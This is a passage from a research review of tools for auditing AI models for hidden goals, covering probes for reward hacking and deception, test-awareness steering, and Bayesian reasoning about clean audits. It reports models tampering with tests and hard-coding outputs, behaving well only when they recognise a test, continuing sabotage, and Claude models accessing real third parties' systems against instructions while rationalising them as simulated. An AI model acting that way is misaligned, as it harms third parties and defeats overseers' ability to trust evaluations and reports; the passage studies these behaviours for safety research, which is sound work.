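*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but gives more detail on how cheating was labelled. The model had three turns to solve each programming problem. It could edit the file that tested its code in one environment, but only read it in the other. A judge model compared the original and final files and marked four kinds of shortcut: tampering with tests, hard-coding the expected outputs, adding special cases for the visible inputs, and bypassing the evaluation. The evidence for each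 is in the files, so the labels don't depend on judging what the model believed. A second judge model agreed with the labels on 95.9% of the attempts it checked, and agreement was 97.0% in a human audit of 305 attempts.

Even with clear evidence, the researchers had to choose what to count as cheating. Suppose a model deletes one failing test but another test still fails. If only successful cheating counts, this attempt is labelled negative and the probe is trained not to flag it. Jiang and colleagues labelled attempts as cheating whether or not they worked, and found that this substantially improved detection.

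*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) labelled its monitor's training data by which model produced it, rather than by whether the model was reward hacking at the time. One model was fine-tuned on ordinary examples and the other entirely on examples of reward hacking, so the monitor could learn to recognise the traces of fine-tuning. The paper also tested the monitor on models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, but those models would carry similar traces.

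A few suspicious lines barely raise the average score of a long file, so Jiang and colleagues' main probe for use while the model is still writing averages only the eight highest token scores. If eight tokens out of 600 score 20 and the rest score 2, the probe gives 20, while the average over all tokens is only 2.2. Combined with other readings of the activations and some simple features of the final files, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds of delay.

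This figure comes from comparing honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so the probe could not score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. But where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the cheating attempts changed them. Comparing the test file before and after each attempt would expose most of those without a probe. Activations are more useful when the final files show no sign of cheating, or when a developer wants to stop the model before it finishes.

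The researchers then penalised the model during reinforcement learning whenever the probe's score was high. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probe stayed accurate as the model changed, although earlier studies had warned that a model under this pressure could learn to fool it.

### Topic, role, awareness or aim

The invented probe with direction (3, 1) can both flag truthful text and miss lies if the first number in an activation measures how much a text is about dishonesty and the second measures whether the model is stating something it represents as false. Both numbers were higher in the dishonest training examples, so the probe uses both. A truthful article about fraud, with the activation (5, 1), scores 16 and is flagged, while a lie about a train timetable, with the activation (1, 4), scores 7 and is missed.

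Goodfire's direction can be active when a model merely reads about cheating. To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the web texts that activate it most strongly. One describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only when somebody runs a speed test. Another describes a program that turned aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. These texts are good evidence that the direction has to do with gaming a measure, but a developer needs more than a high score to conclude that the model itself is cheating.

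Other studies suggest that deception probes pick up more than the topic. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained probes on simple facts, tested them on ten richer sets of deceptive conversations, and concluded that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe built on Qwen also detected deception in two other model families. Activations from different families are not directly comparable, so the researchers described each one by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. The probe also worked across languages and on lies produced by a different kind of prompt.

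This transfer makes it less likely that the probe simply reacts to certain words. But it may still detect a model playing the part of a liar, because prompts that ask for this role produce the lies in both training and testing. Cooney and colleagues retrained the 2025 probe on a wider range of examples, but this did not resolve the question. Its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies went from 0.84 to 0.81, and accuracy rose on some models and fell on others.

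A probe may also detect that a model is aware of an opportunity to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate activation measures for whether a solution is correct, whether it will pass the grader, and how to exploit the grader. The researchers apply these measures to a fixed set of honest, cheating and simply wrong programs throughout training, so any change in the scores comes from a change in the model rather than in the code it writes. However, a model reviewing someone else's code should also represent that a wrong program will pass, and this representation becomes part of cheating only if the model acts on it.

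Probes learn correlations, so testing whether a model acts on what a probe detects requires an intervention, such as steering against the probe's direction to see whether the cheating stops. Even a clear effect can be misread, because a direction can change the output without making it more truthful, as the false confessions that honesty steering produced in AuditBench show. The success of Jiang and colleagues' penalty shows that their score follows cheating closely enough to train on. It doesn't test whether the model acts on what the probe detects, because reinforcement learning can change many parts of a model besides the activations that the probe reads.

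### From a deceptive act to a standing goal

A probe's score applies to the text the model is processing at that moment. Anthropic's probe gave low scores to coding questions dated 2023, although the same model was disposed to write vulnerable code when the date was 2024. This is right for monitoring, which is meant to catch bad behaviour when it is about to happen, but an auditor wants to detect the disposition even when nothing triggers it.

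Deception and misaligned goals can occur separately, so a lie detector can miss a misaligned goal or fire when there isn't one. For example, when the model with the 52 reward-model biases adds chocolate to a recipe, there is no lie to detect until someone asks about the chocolate. The detector could also fire on GPT-4's false report to its manager, even if the model had no aim beyond that conversation.

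Auditors can try to connect deception with goals by asking a model what its goals are and running a lie detector on the answer. Cooney and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models this way, asking, for example, whether a model deliberately invents citations. They also asked control questions about behaviours the model did not have. The method works only if the model represents its own goal well enough to lie about it. Cooney and colleagues think someone could probably train a model that has a misaligned goal but is not aware enough of the goal to report it, even when answering honestly.

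Such answers can be unreliable. Llama 3.3 70B, the base of the AuditBench models, has no planted goal, but it falsely answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden aims, including whether it had a hidden objective. The open replica of the model with the 52 biases, built from the same Llama, also answered that it had a hidden objective. But it answered that its training had not taught it to exploit specific reward-model biases, and that it had a secret objective to take over the world. Even if a detector correctly judged all these answers sincere, the auditor would still not know the model's goal.

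A signal would be better evidence of a goal if it appeared whenever a model worked towards the same outcome, whatever means it used. The shortcuts that Jiang and colleagues studied come close to this case, since deleting a test and hard-coding an answer are both ways to pass the grader. But their prompts encouraged these shortcuts. In the environment with editable tests, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass, by any means necessary. The detectors still worked on attempts made without such permission, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00. But under a neutral prompt with read-only tests, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts, so most of the cheating in the training data came from following instructions rather than from a goal that the model brought to every task.

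## Can the tools explain misbehaviour that has already been seen?

An investigator whose model has already misbehaved is in much the same position as the engineer with the mislabelled husky, and can often get a good output from the same prompt for comparison. Explanation methods should therefore work better here than in a search for an unknown goal. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such investigations since 2025. In some, the main evidence came from a white-box tool, while in others the investigators learned more by editing the transcript and rerunning the model.

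### Ranking features by their part in a bad answer

A model that learns one narrow bad habit sometimes misbehaves much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on insecure code or wrong medical advice, for instance, it may give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI first studied this by comparing GPT-4o before and after such training. Its researchers picked the SAE features whose activations had changed most, steered the model with each one, and found a feature for a misaligned persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that features for helpful assistants promote good behaviour and had weakened during the training.

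Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out two weaknesses in this approach. The features that change most may not cause the bad answers, and the investigator needs a closely related model that behaves well. Their alternative ranks features using only the faulty model. They took a model with emergent misalignment from training on inaccurate health information and used prompts that it answered sometimes well and sometimes badly. This gave them 35 pairs, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

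For each answer, they estimated how much every feature had contributed to it. Let $a_t$ be the activations at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activations over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$. The loss $L$ is lower when the answer is more probable, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. Setting the feature back to its average value would raise the loss by about

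$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Computing the exact change would take a separate run for every feature, and the SAEs that Dupre la Tour and Mossing use typically have two million features.

Suppose a feature has the value 5 at some token, its average is 1, and the gradient along it is −0.2 for the bad answer. Then $\delta$ = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so resetting the feature to its average would cut the bad answer's probability to about 45% of its original value. If the gradient is +0.1 for the good answer, $\delta$ is −0.4, and the difference between the two $\delta$ values is 1.2. The researchers average this difference over tokens and pairs, and rank the features by the result. Even a feature with a much steeper gradient scores zero if it is at its average value, because it could have produced the bad answer but did not do so here.

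Saliency maps apply the same idea to pixels. Unlike pixels, features are the same in every prompt, so averaging their scores across prompts makes sense. But like plain gradients, the method can miss a cause where the loss is locally flat.

Some of the top 100 features had "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral" among their closest words. Many of the 100 made the misaligned model behave better when subtracted, and many made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse when added, as judged by GPT-5. Compared with 100 features chosen by their change in activation, more of these features had these effects, and their average effect was larger.

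Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the experiment with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature topped both rankings. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% in one experiment and undesirable validation by 40% in the other, more than any other feature they tried. They named it the "provocative" feature because it was most active on long, emotional political arguments and steering with it produced inflammatory text.

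Those two percentages measure what the feature can do to a model that behaves normally. The attribution scores and the results of subtracting features in the faulty model are better evidence about the original bad answers. A grader may also mark incendiary writing as misaligned regardless of what produced it, so part of the effect could reflect a provocative tone rather than a misaligned goal.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not measure how much a reader could have worked out from the answers alone. Someone reading 35 bad answers might have called the model provocative, but would probably not have linked that to excessive agreement with users. Models that reason in writing give a reader more evidence, and OpenAI found mentions of a "bad boy persona" in the reasoning of some misaligned models. GPT-4o answers without written reasoning, so an investigator has to examine its internals or experiment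 on it.

### A safety score that looked too good

In 2025, Anthropic had the opposite problem when Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic then subtracted from the model's activations a direction that represents being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

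A transcript can show that a model suspects it is being tested if the model writes that down, but it can't show what the model would have done without the suspicion. Researchers can try to find out by making the tests more realistic, though the model may still notice. Steering keeps the prompt the same and changes only the model's activations, so researchers can check whether the suspicion affects its behaviour. Steering results are therefore stronger evidence than the later descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations that mentioned tests.

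The 8% figure is not the rate users would see, because the tests deliberately put the model in tempting situations. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness that it was being tested, so the rate in a fully convincing test could be higher. But steering can also have unrelated effects, like the false confessions in AuditBench. Steering equally hard in random directions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did with random features, gives an idea of how much disturbance to expect. Still, the Sonnet 4.5 result shows that nobody could take the original 0% at face value.

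### What the models wrote about their situation

Anthropic's investigation of several incidents in 2026 shows how badly a transcript can mislead. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it, and they took harmful actions against third parties' systems. Anthropic's first report, on July 30, described three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly written that everything they could reach was simulated.

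Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later gave the full analysis and reported a fourth incident. In it, the company says it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

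Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. To test whether the model could recognise the real internet, the investigators showed each piece of evidence from the transcript, without its surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its steps and described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72%. The remaining steps did not address whether the system was real.

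The investigators also stopped the transcript at many points to ask the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, it said it might be in about 88% of answers, but less than 200 steps later it did so in only about 15%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it had admitted some chance of real harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

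These answers show that the model's stated belief shifted with things unrelated to the evidence, but they don't show what drove its actions. To test that, Anthropic edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan and let it continue from there. When the edit added technical signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations with or without those signs.

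Anthropic reads this as a sign that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. But the model may still have thought a simulation much more likely, since one continuation mentioned "a very complete simulation" as an alternative. The next edit gives this reading some support. When a line in the transcript stated unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model never took its original route, although in 22% of continuations it searched for a simulated version of the same thing. So the model's actions depended on whether it took the target to be real, but only evidence it couldn't explain away changed them.

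The investigators found that the model's own recent activity was another cause. They inserted a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the message came immediately before its next step, and in 40% when three steps came in between. Anthropic calls this momentum, and suspects that it also biased how the model interpreted new evidence. An engineer could use this finding, for instance by repeating the restriction during a long task.

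### Telling one motive from another

Anthropic also distinguished between two possible reasons for what Claude Opus 4.7 did by adding different information to the transcript. The model had correctly written that its target was a real company. It might have been indifferent to harming one, or it might have assumed that it had permission.

| Information added | Continuations in which the model accessed the real system |
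|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. With the banner, nearly all the remaining access was to read data, not to change anything. The transcript had been a fair guide here, because the model had repeatedly written that the company was part of the exercise, but it could not show how little evidence supported that assumption. When the investigators asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not have such permission.

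In a third incident, an unreleased research model eventually recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs, so the original transcript could have misled a reader into thinking the model would reliably stop once it understood the situation. The model always stopped when the investigators started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never stopped when they started it with a statement that the target was simulated. The belief written in its reasoning strongly affected this model's behaviour, so a bias in how it arrived at that belief was dangerous in itself.

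All of these experiments are black-box, and they resemble moving the coin in CoinRun more than drawing a heat map. The continuations begin partway through a transcript that already contains misbehaviour, a language model simulates the replies from the outside systems, and other language models do most of the grading. Because of these limits, comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more reliable than any single percentage.

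### What the activations added

Anthropic also used white-box tools to test whether Mythos 5 represented its surroundings as real while calling them simulated. Its statements would be deceptive, rather than merely biased, only if it did.

One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences, although the model had written no such words. Descriptions from the other tool, the natural language autoencoder, indicated that something was real in 44 (19%) of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated.

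Anthropic considers these results weak and inconclusive on their own. One reason for caution is that part of the autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it describes, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 took most of the evidence to be real. A description such as "the network is real" might therefore reflect the autoencoder's own interpretation of the activation rather than a belief that the model was using. The 19% also lacks a control like the one for the template lens.

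The autoencoder's descriptions also mentioned rationalisation. In 4% of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had denied doing harm, they consistently included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only summarise the text.

The investigators found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where the research model said it would not act against a real target but carried on anyway. They found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes it less likely that the autoencoder produces such phrases at random, but it doesn't rule out the benign explanation, because answers where the model stops contain no argument for continuing.

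Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, since researchers have the most experience with them. But the written reasoning led to the mistaken account in July. It also misled new monitors that Anthropic tried out, which missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. The white-box tools need much less accuracy to warn that something is wrong than to prove a motive.

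Anthropic also searched its training data for what caused the fault, but did not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Without knowing the cause, Anthropic still reduced the biased reasoning by adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour. In simulated versions of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

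None of the incidents gives evidence of a hidden goal. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task, no attempts to evade oversight, and no coordination between models. The investigation explains how models kept pursuing a task their developers had given them when they should have stopped.

### Test awareness as a score

Anthropic has since made white-box readings a routine part of its audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored several internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means that the readings link it to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the system card, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus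 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

The post's main complaint is that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A high score doesn't settle this, because the connection to a choice that it requires is a judge's interpretation of readings and text. A figure of 43% could mean that awareness changed nearly half of the outcomes, or that the model represented the test in its activations when it chose but would have done the same thing anyway. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from such tools as suggestive until someone tests them, and the Sonnet 4.5 audit included a test of that kind.

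### Two teams change course

The Sonnet 4.5 result influenced researchers outside Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used it as the first example in his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It now starts from a safety problem and tries the simplest method that might help.

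Nanda and colleagues want every project to have a proxy task, a concrete task whose measurable result shows whether the research is getting closer to its real aim. They draw this lesson from their own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations from a few features, but could not tell how much an improvement on that measure mattered. They learned more from trying to use SAEs for specific tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

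Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms in neural networks. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on catching misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

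Better tools are needed partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. There are also more incidents to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Neither reason shows that the present tools are good enough. Edited transcripts provided most of the causal evidence in the incident investigation, and they will remain available even if models write down less of their reasoning.

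Some researchers worry that the change gives up on real understanding. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can predict how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its effects, let alone its effects within ten years. Ngo thinks much of the field no longer aims for the kind of understanding that could solve misalignment, and that pragmatic interpretability is another step away from that goal, though a more principled one than most.

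Others in the discussion replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that such improvements could substantially reduce the risk from AI even if nothing solves the problem completely. The post leaves room for both modest work and ambitious reverse-engineering, and it accepts that the larger goals might be reachable with more time and investment.

The two sides disagree mainly about how far researchers can get without a deeper theory. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports the pragmatists' view, because the team needed only one usable direction and an experiment, not an account of how the model recognises a test. The Mythos 5 investigation is a better example for Ngo's side, because the investigators had a readable description of the activations and still could not tell whether "building a justification" referred to the model's motive or to the paragraph it was writing. A proxy task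 might help, such as one using models whose beliefs researchers have controlled in training, but somebody would first have to work out how a belief and a description of a belief differ inside a network.

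## How much should it reassure us when the tools find nothing?

An investigator who knows that a model has misbehaved can keep looking until they find a cause, but an auditor whose tools find nothing has to decide how much that result should reassure them. Assurance is justified confidence that a model lacks a given fault. The assurance a clean audit provides depends on how likely a hidden goal was before the audit, how often the tools find a hidden goal when one exists, and how often they raise an alarm about a model that has none.

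### What a clean result leaves

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, so the chance for any one model is 10% before testing. (This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.) An auditor tests them all with a tool that detects 58% of hidden goals, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and never flags a model without one. The tool flags 58 models and passes 942, including 42 with a hidden goal. The chance that a model that passes has a hidden goal is therefore 42/942, or about 4.5%. A tool that detects 99% of hidden goals would miss one and pass 901 models, which lowers the chance to about 0.1%.

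Let $p$ be the chance of a hidden goal before the audit, $s$ the catch rate, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of innocent models that the tool flags. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

When hidden goals are rare and the tool raises no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the risk by roughly $1-s$, the share of hidden goals the tool misses. This factor is 0.42 for the first tool and 0.01 for the second.

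The initial estimate of how likely the model is to be misaligned matters as much as the tool. After a clean result from the 58% tool, someone who started at 1% should lower their estimate to 0.4%, and someone who started at 50% should lower theirs to 30%. They can therefore disagree about whether to release the model even if they agree completely about the audit.

Running the tool again may not help. If each run had an independent 58% chance of success, five clean runs would reduce the risk from 10% to about 0.15%. But if the tool always finds some kinds of goal and never finds others, repeating it adds no information. AuditBench suggests that real tools are partly like this. Its best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, so it must have averaged about 31% on those trained on conversations. After one clean result, the remaining risk would be 1.7% if the hidden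 goal were as easy to find as those in the document-trained models, and 7.1% if it were as hard to find as those in the conversation-trained models.

### Why success on planted behaviours is not a catch rate

The 58% above comes from a different setting and doesn't really fit here. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues required their investigator to make ten guesses in every run, so it could never conclude that there was nothing to find. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, but someone auditing a real model would have ten guesses and no answer key to check them against.

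The figure is also the highest of 13 set-ups, so it slightly overestimates how well the tool would do next time. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, covering six of the 14 behaviours, and their reported results include those six. Someone auditing a new model can't practise on it already knowing the answer.

A more basic problem is that a catch rate is an average over only the goals that were tested. In AuditBench, those are 14 behaviours that researchers thought of and trained in by known methods. An auditor wants the average over the goals ordinary training might produce, and nobody has a sample of those. Narrow fine-tuning may make planted behaviours easier to find than real ones, and training a model to deny them may make them harder, so it isn't clear whether 58% is too high or too low.

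Even if researchers could make planted goals that closely resembled real ones, they would need many of them to test a tool. A tool with catch rate $s$ finds all of $n$ independent goals with probability $s^n$. If it succeeded on all 56 AuditBench models, researchers could be 95% confident only that its catch rate was above about 95%. For them to be equally confident that the rate was above 99%, the tool would have to find 299 out of 299 goals.

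Searches of real records have the same limit. Anthropic at first missed the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents because it relied on a quick search by an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the overlooked set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the scan.

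### What an alarm is worth

The chance of a hidden goal after an alarm is

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the tool that detects 58% of misaligned models also flags 10% of aligned ones. Among the 1,000 models, it raises 58 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 39% of its alarms are correct. The table shows other combinations of detection and false-alarm rates, again assuming that 10% of the models are misaligned.

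| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% |
| 58% | 1% | 4.5% | 87% |
| 58% | 10% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 58% | 50% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.1% | 52% |

The false-alarm rate hardly changes how much a clean result should reassure us unless it is very high, but even a modest rate makes an alarm much less convincing. Measuring that rate requires models with nothing hidden, and the main benchmarks don't have any. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, every Pando model follows a planted rule, and the 2025 exercise with four teams used a single model, which had a concealed objective. CHIVE includes both true and false claims, but they are about what causes a behaviour, not whether a model has a goal.

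When researchers have included innocent models in their tests, false alarms have been common. In the auditing game about deliberate underperformance, the team at first flagged all three innocent models. The introspection adapter often described behaviours that nobody had planted when it was attached to an ordinary Llama. These are small tests of particular methods, but they don't support the assumption of zero false alarms.

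An innocent model is also hard to define. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks before planting new ones, so a guess scored as wrong in AuditBench may describe a real fault. An untouched model has no planted goal, but it may still have a misaligned one.

An alarm has one advantage over a clean result, because it gives the auditor something to check. If a tool suggests that a model favours one country's interests, the auditor can write policy questions and read the model's answers. If the alarm is false, the auditor loses some time. After a clean result, the auditor can only search for something else.

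### Can anyone show that a goal is absent?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that studying a model's internals will not reliably show whether an advanced AI is deceptive, though he had once thought it realistically could. The argument for studying internals is that a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but faking the computation that produces the writing would be much harder. Nanda thinks this applies a double standard, because it counts the flaws of behavioural testing but not the equally deep flaws of the tools that read internals.

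Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He gives several reasons why the tools will probably fall short of that. They miss things, because a network can spread one concept across many neurons and a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly. Researchers also don't have a known correct account of what a network is doing to check their tools against, so they rely on proxies of uneven quality. And networks seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside the parts that people can interpret. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the interpretable part, but he isn't sure.

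Nanda's most important reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Finding the circuitry for a deceptive plan is evidence of deception, but a researcher who finds nothing needs to know how much of the network the search covered and how much it needed to cover. Nanda asks whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or whether it would take 99.99%.

One suggested way around this is to build a working copy of the model from only the parts that researchers understand, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Nanda agrees that this could work in principle, but he questions what counts as "understanding" a part. A feature with a sensible label can still carry extra information in its exact strength, and many rules that make sense individually might combine into something nobody foresaw.

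He is less certain about the long run, because research is hard to forecast and he does not claim to know what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might find. His argument also applies to behavioural tests, which he does not expect to reach high reliability either.

Nanda concludes that developers should use several imperfect methods together. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple, boring and effective. He would use them as a first filter, because they take fewer resources than other checks. But he has also said he would be shocked if probes could be trusted beyond 99% in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

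The case for layering methods depends on their failing on different models, and AuditBench has an example. Some of its models defer to users who are wrong, and others withhold information from users who might harm animals. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found the deference in 17 of 64 runs and the withholding in 60. Using summaries from Petri, the automated auditor, it found the deference in 41 and the withholding in 37. If the failures are independent, an auditor who did one run with each method would find the deference 74% of the time and the withholding 97%, better than either method alone, but would also have twice as many wrong guesses to rule out.

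### When a model suspects a test

The strongest argument for looking inside a model starts from the weakness of behavioural tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He wants something like a brain scan that would very probably reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults.

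Amodei would also keep this scan separate from training, as researchers do with a test set. Developers would train the model by other methods and use the scan to check whether those methods had worked. If they trained on the scan's results, or consulted it too often while adjusting the training, it would stop being an independent check. Any of these tools may become less reliable when developers train a model against it.

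In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic's goal as "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "Most" is a weaker standard than it may seem, because a tool that catches 58% of hidden goals meets it. Anthropic's tools still fall short of that standard, since its agents found the planted objective at most 15% of the time without the training data.

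Amodei's figures also illustrate Nanda's point about missing things. Anthropic had found just over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the features found would be around 3% of the total. They might account for much more than 3% of what the model does, but nobody can say whether a hidden goal would be among them.

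Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, defends the research on different grounds. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists keep studying, because the networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. However, Potts (2025) concedes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he has no success story in AI safety. His example is a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it through further training and a new system prompt, without studying the model's internals.

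Potts then says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest in studying models' internals for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as situations become more adversarial. That prediction has held up well. Later the same year, in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, which is close to the success story he lacked.

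Test awareness has increased since then. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

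In a simple worst case, a model with a hidden goal behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, a behavioural test that would otherwise catch 58% of hidden goals catches only about 2% in one run. A clean result then lowers the risk of a hidden goal from 10% to 9.8%. If suspicion makes no difference to behaviour, a clean result lowers the risk to 4.5%, as before.

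How a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test therefore matters more than how often it suspects one. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model always suspected a test but was fully invariant, its test results would still be reliable. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage this kind of consistency, but they are not evidence of how the model behaves.

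Some evaluators are already cautious about their own clean results. UK AISI tested whether models acting as research agents inside an AI company would continue sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises interpreting these results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and the scenarios cover only some kinds of misalignment. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much test awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

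Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless in all of them, and its written reasoning might not mention the tests. With that access, evaluators can look for test awareness and steer the model to reduce it. This is a good argument for access, but it supports a narrower use than Amodei's brain scan. Steering can remove one reason to distrust a behavioural test, but it doesn't find a misaligned goal, and the test still has to include a situation in which that goal would affect the model's behaviour.

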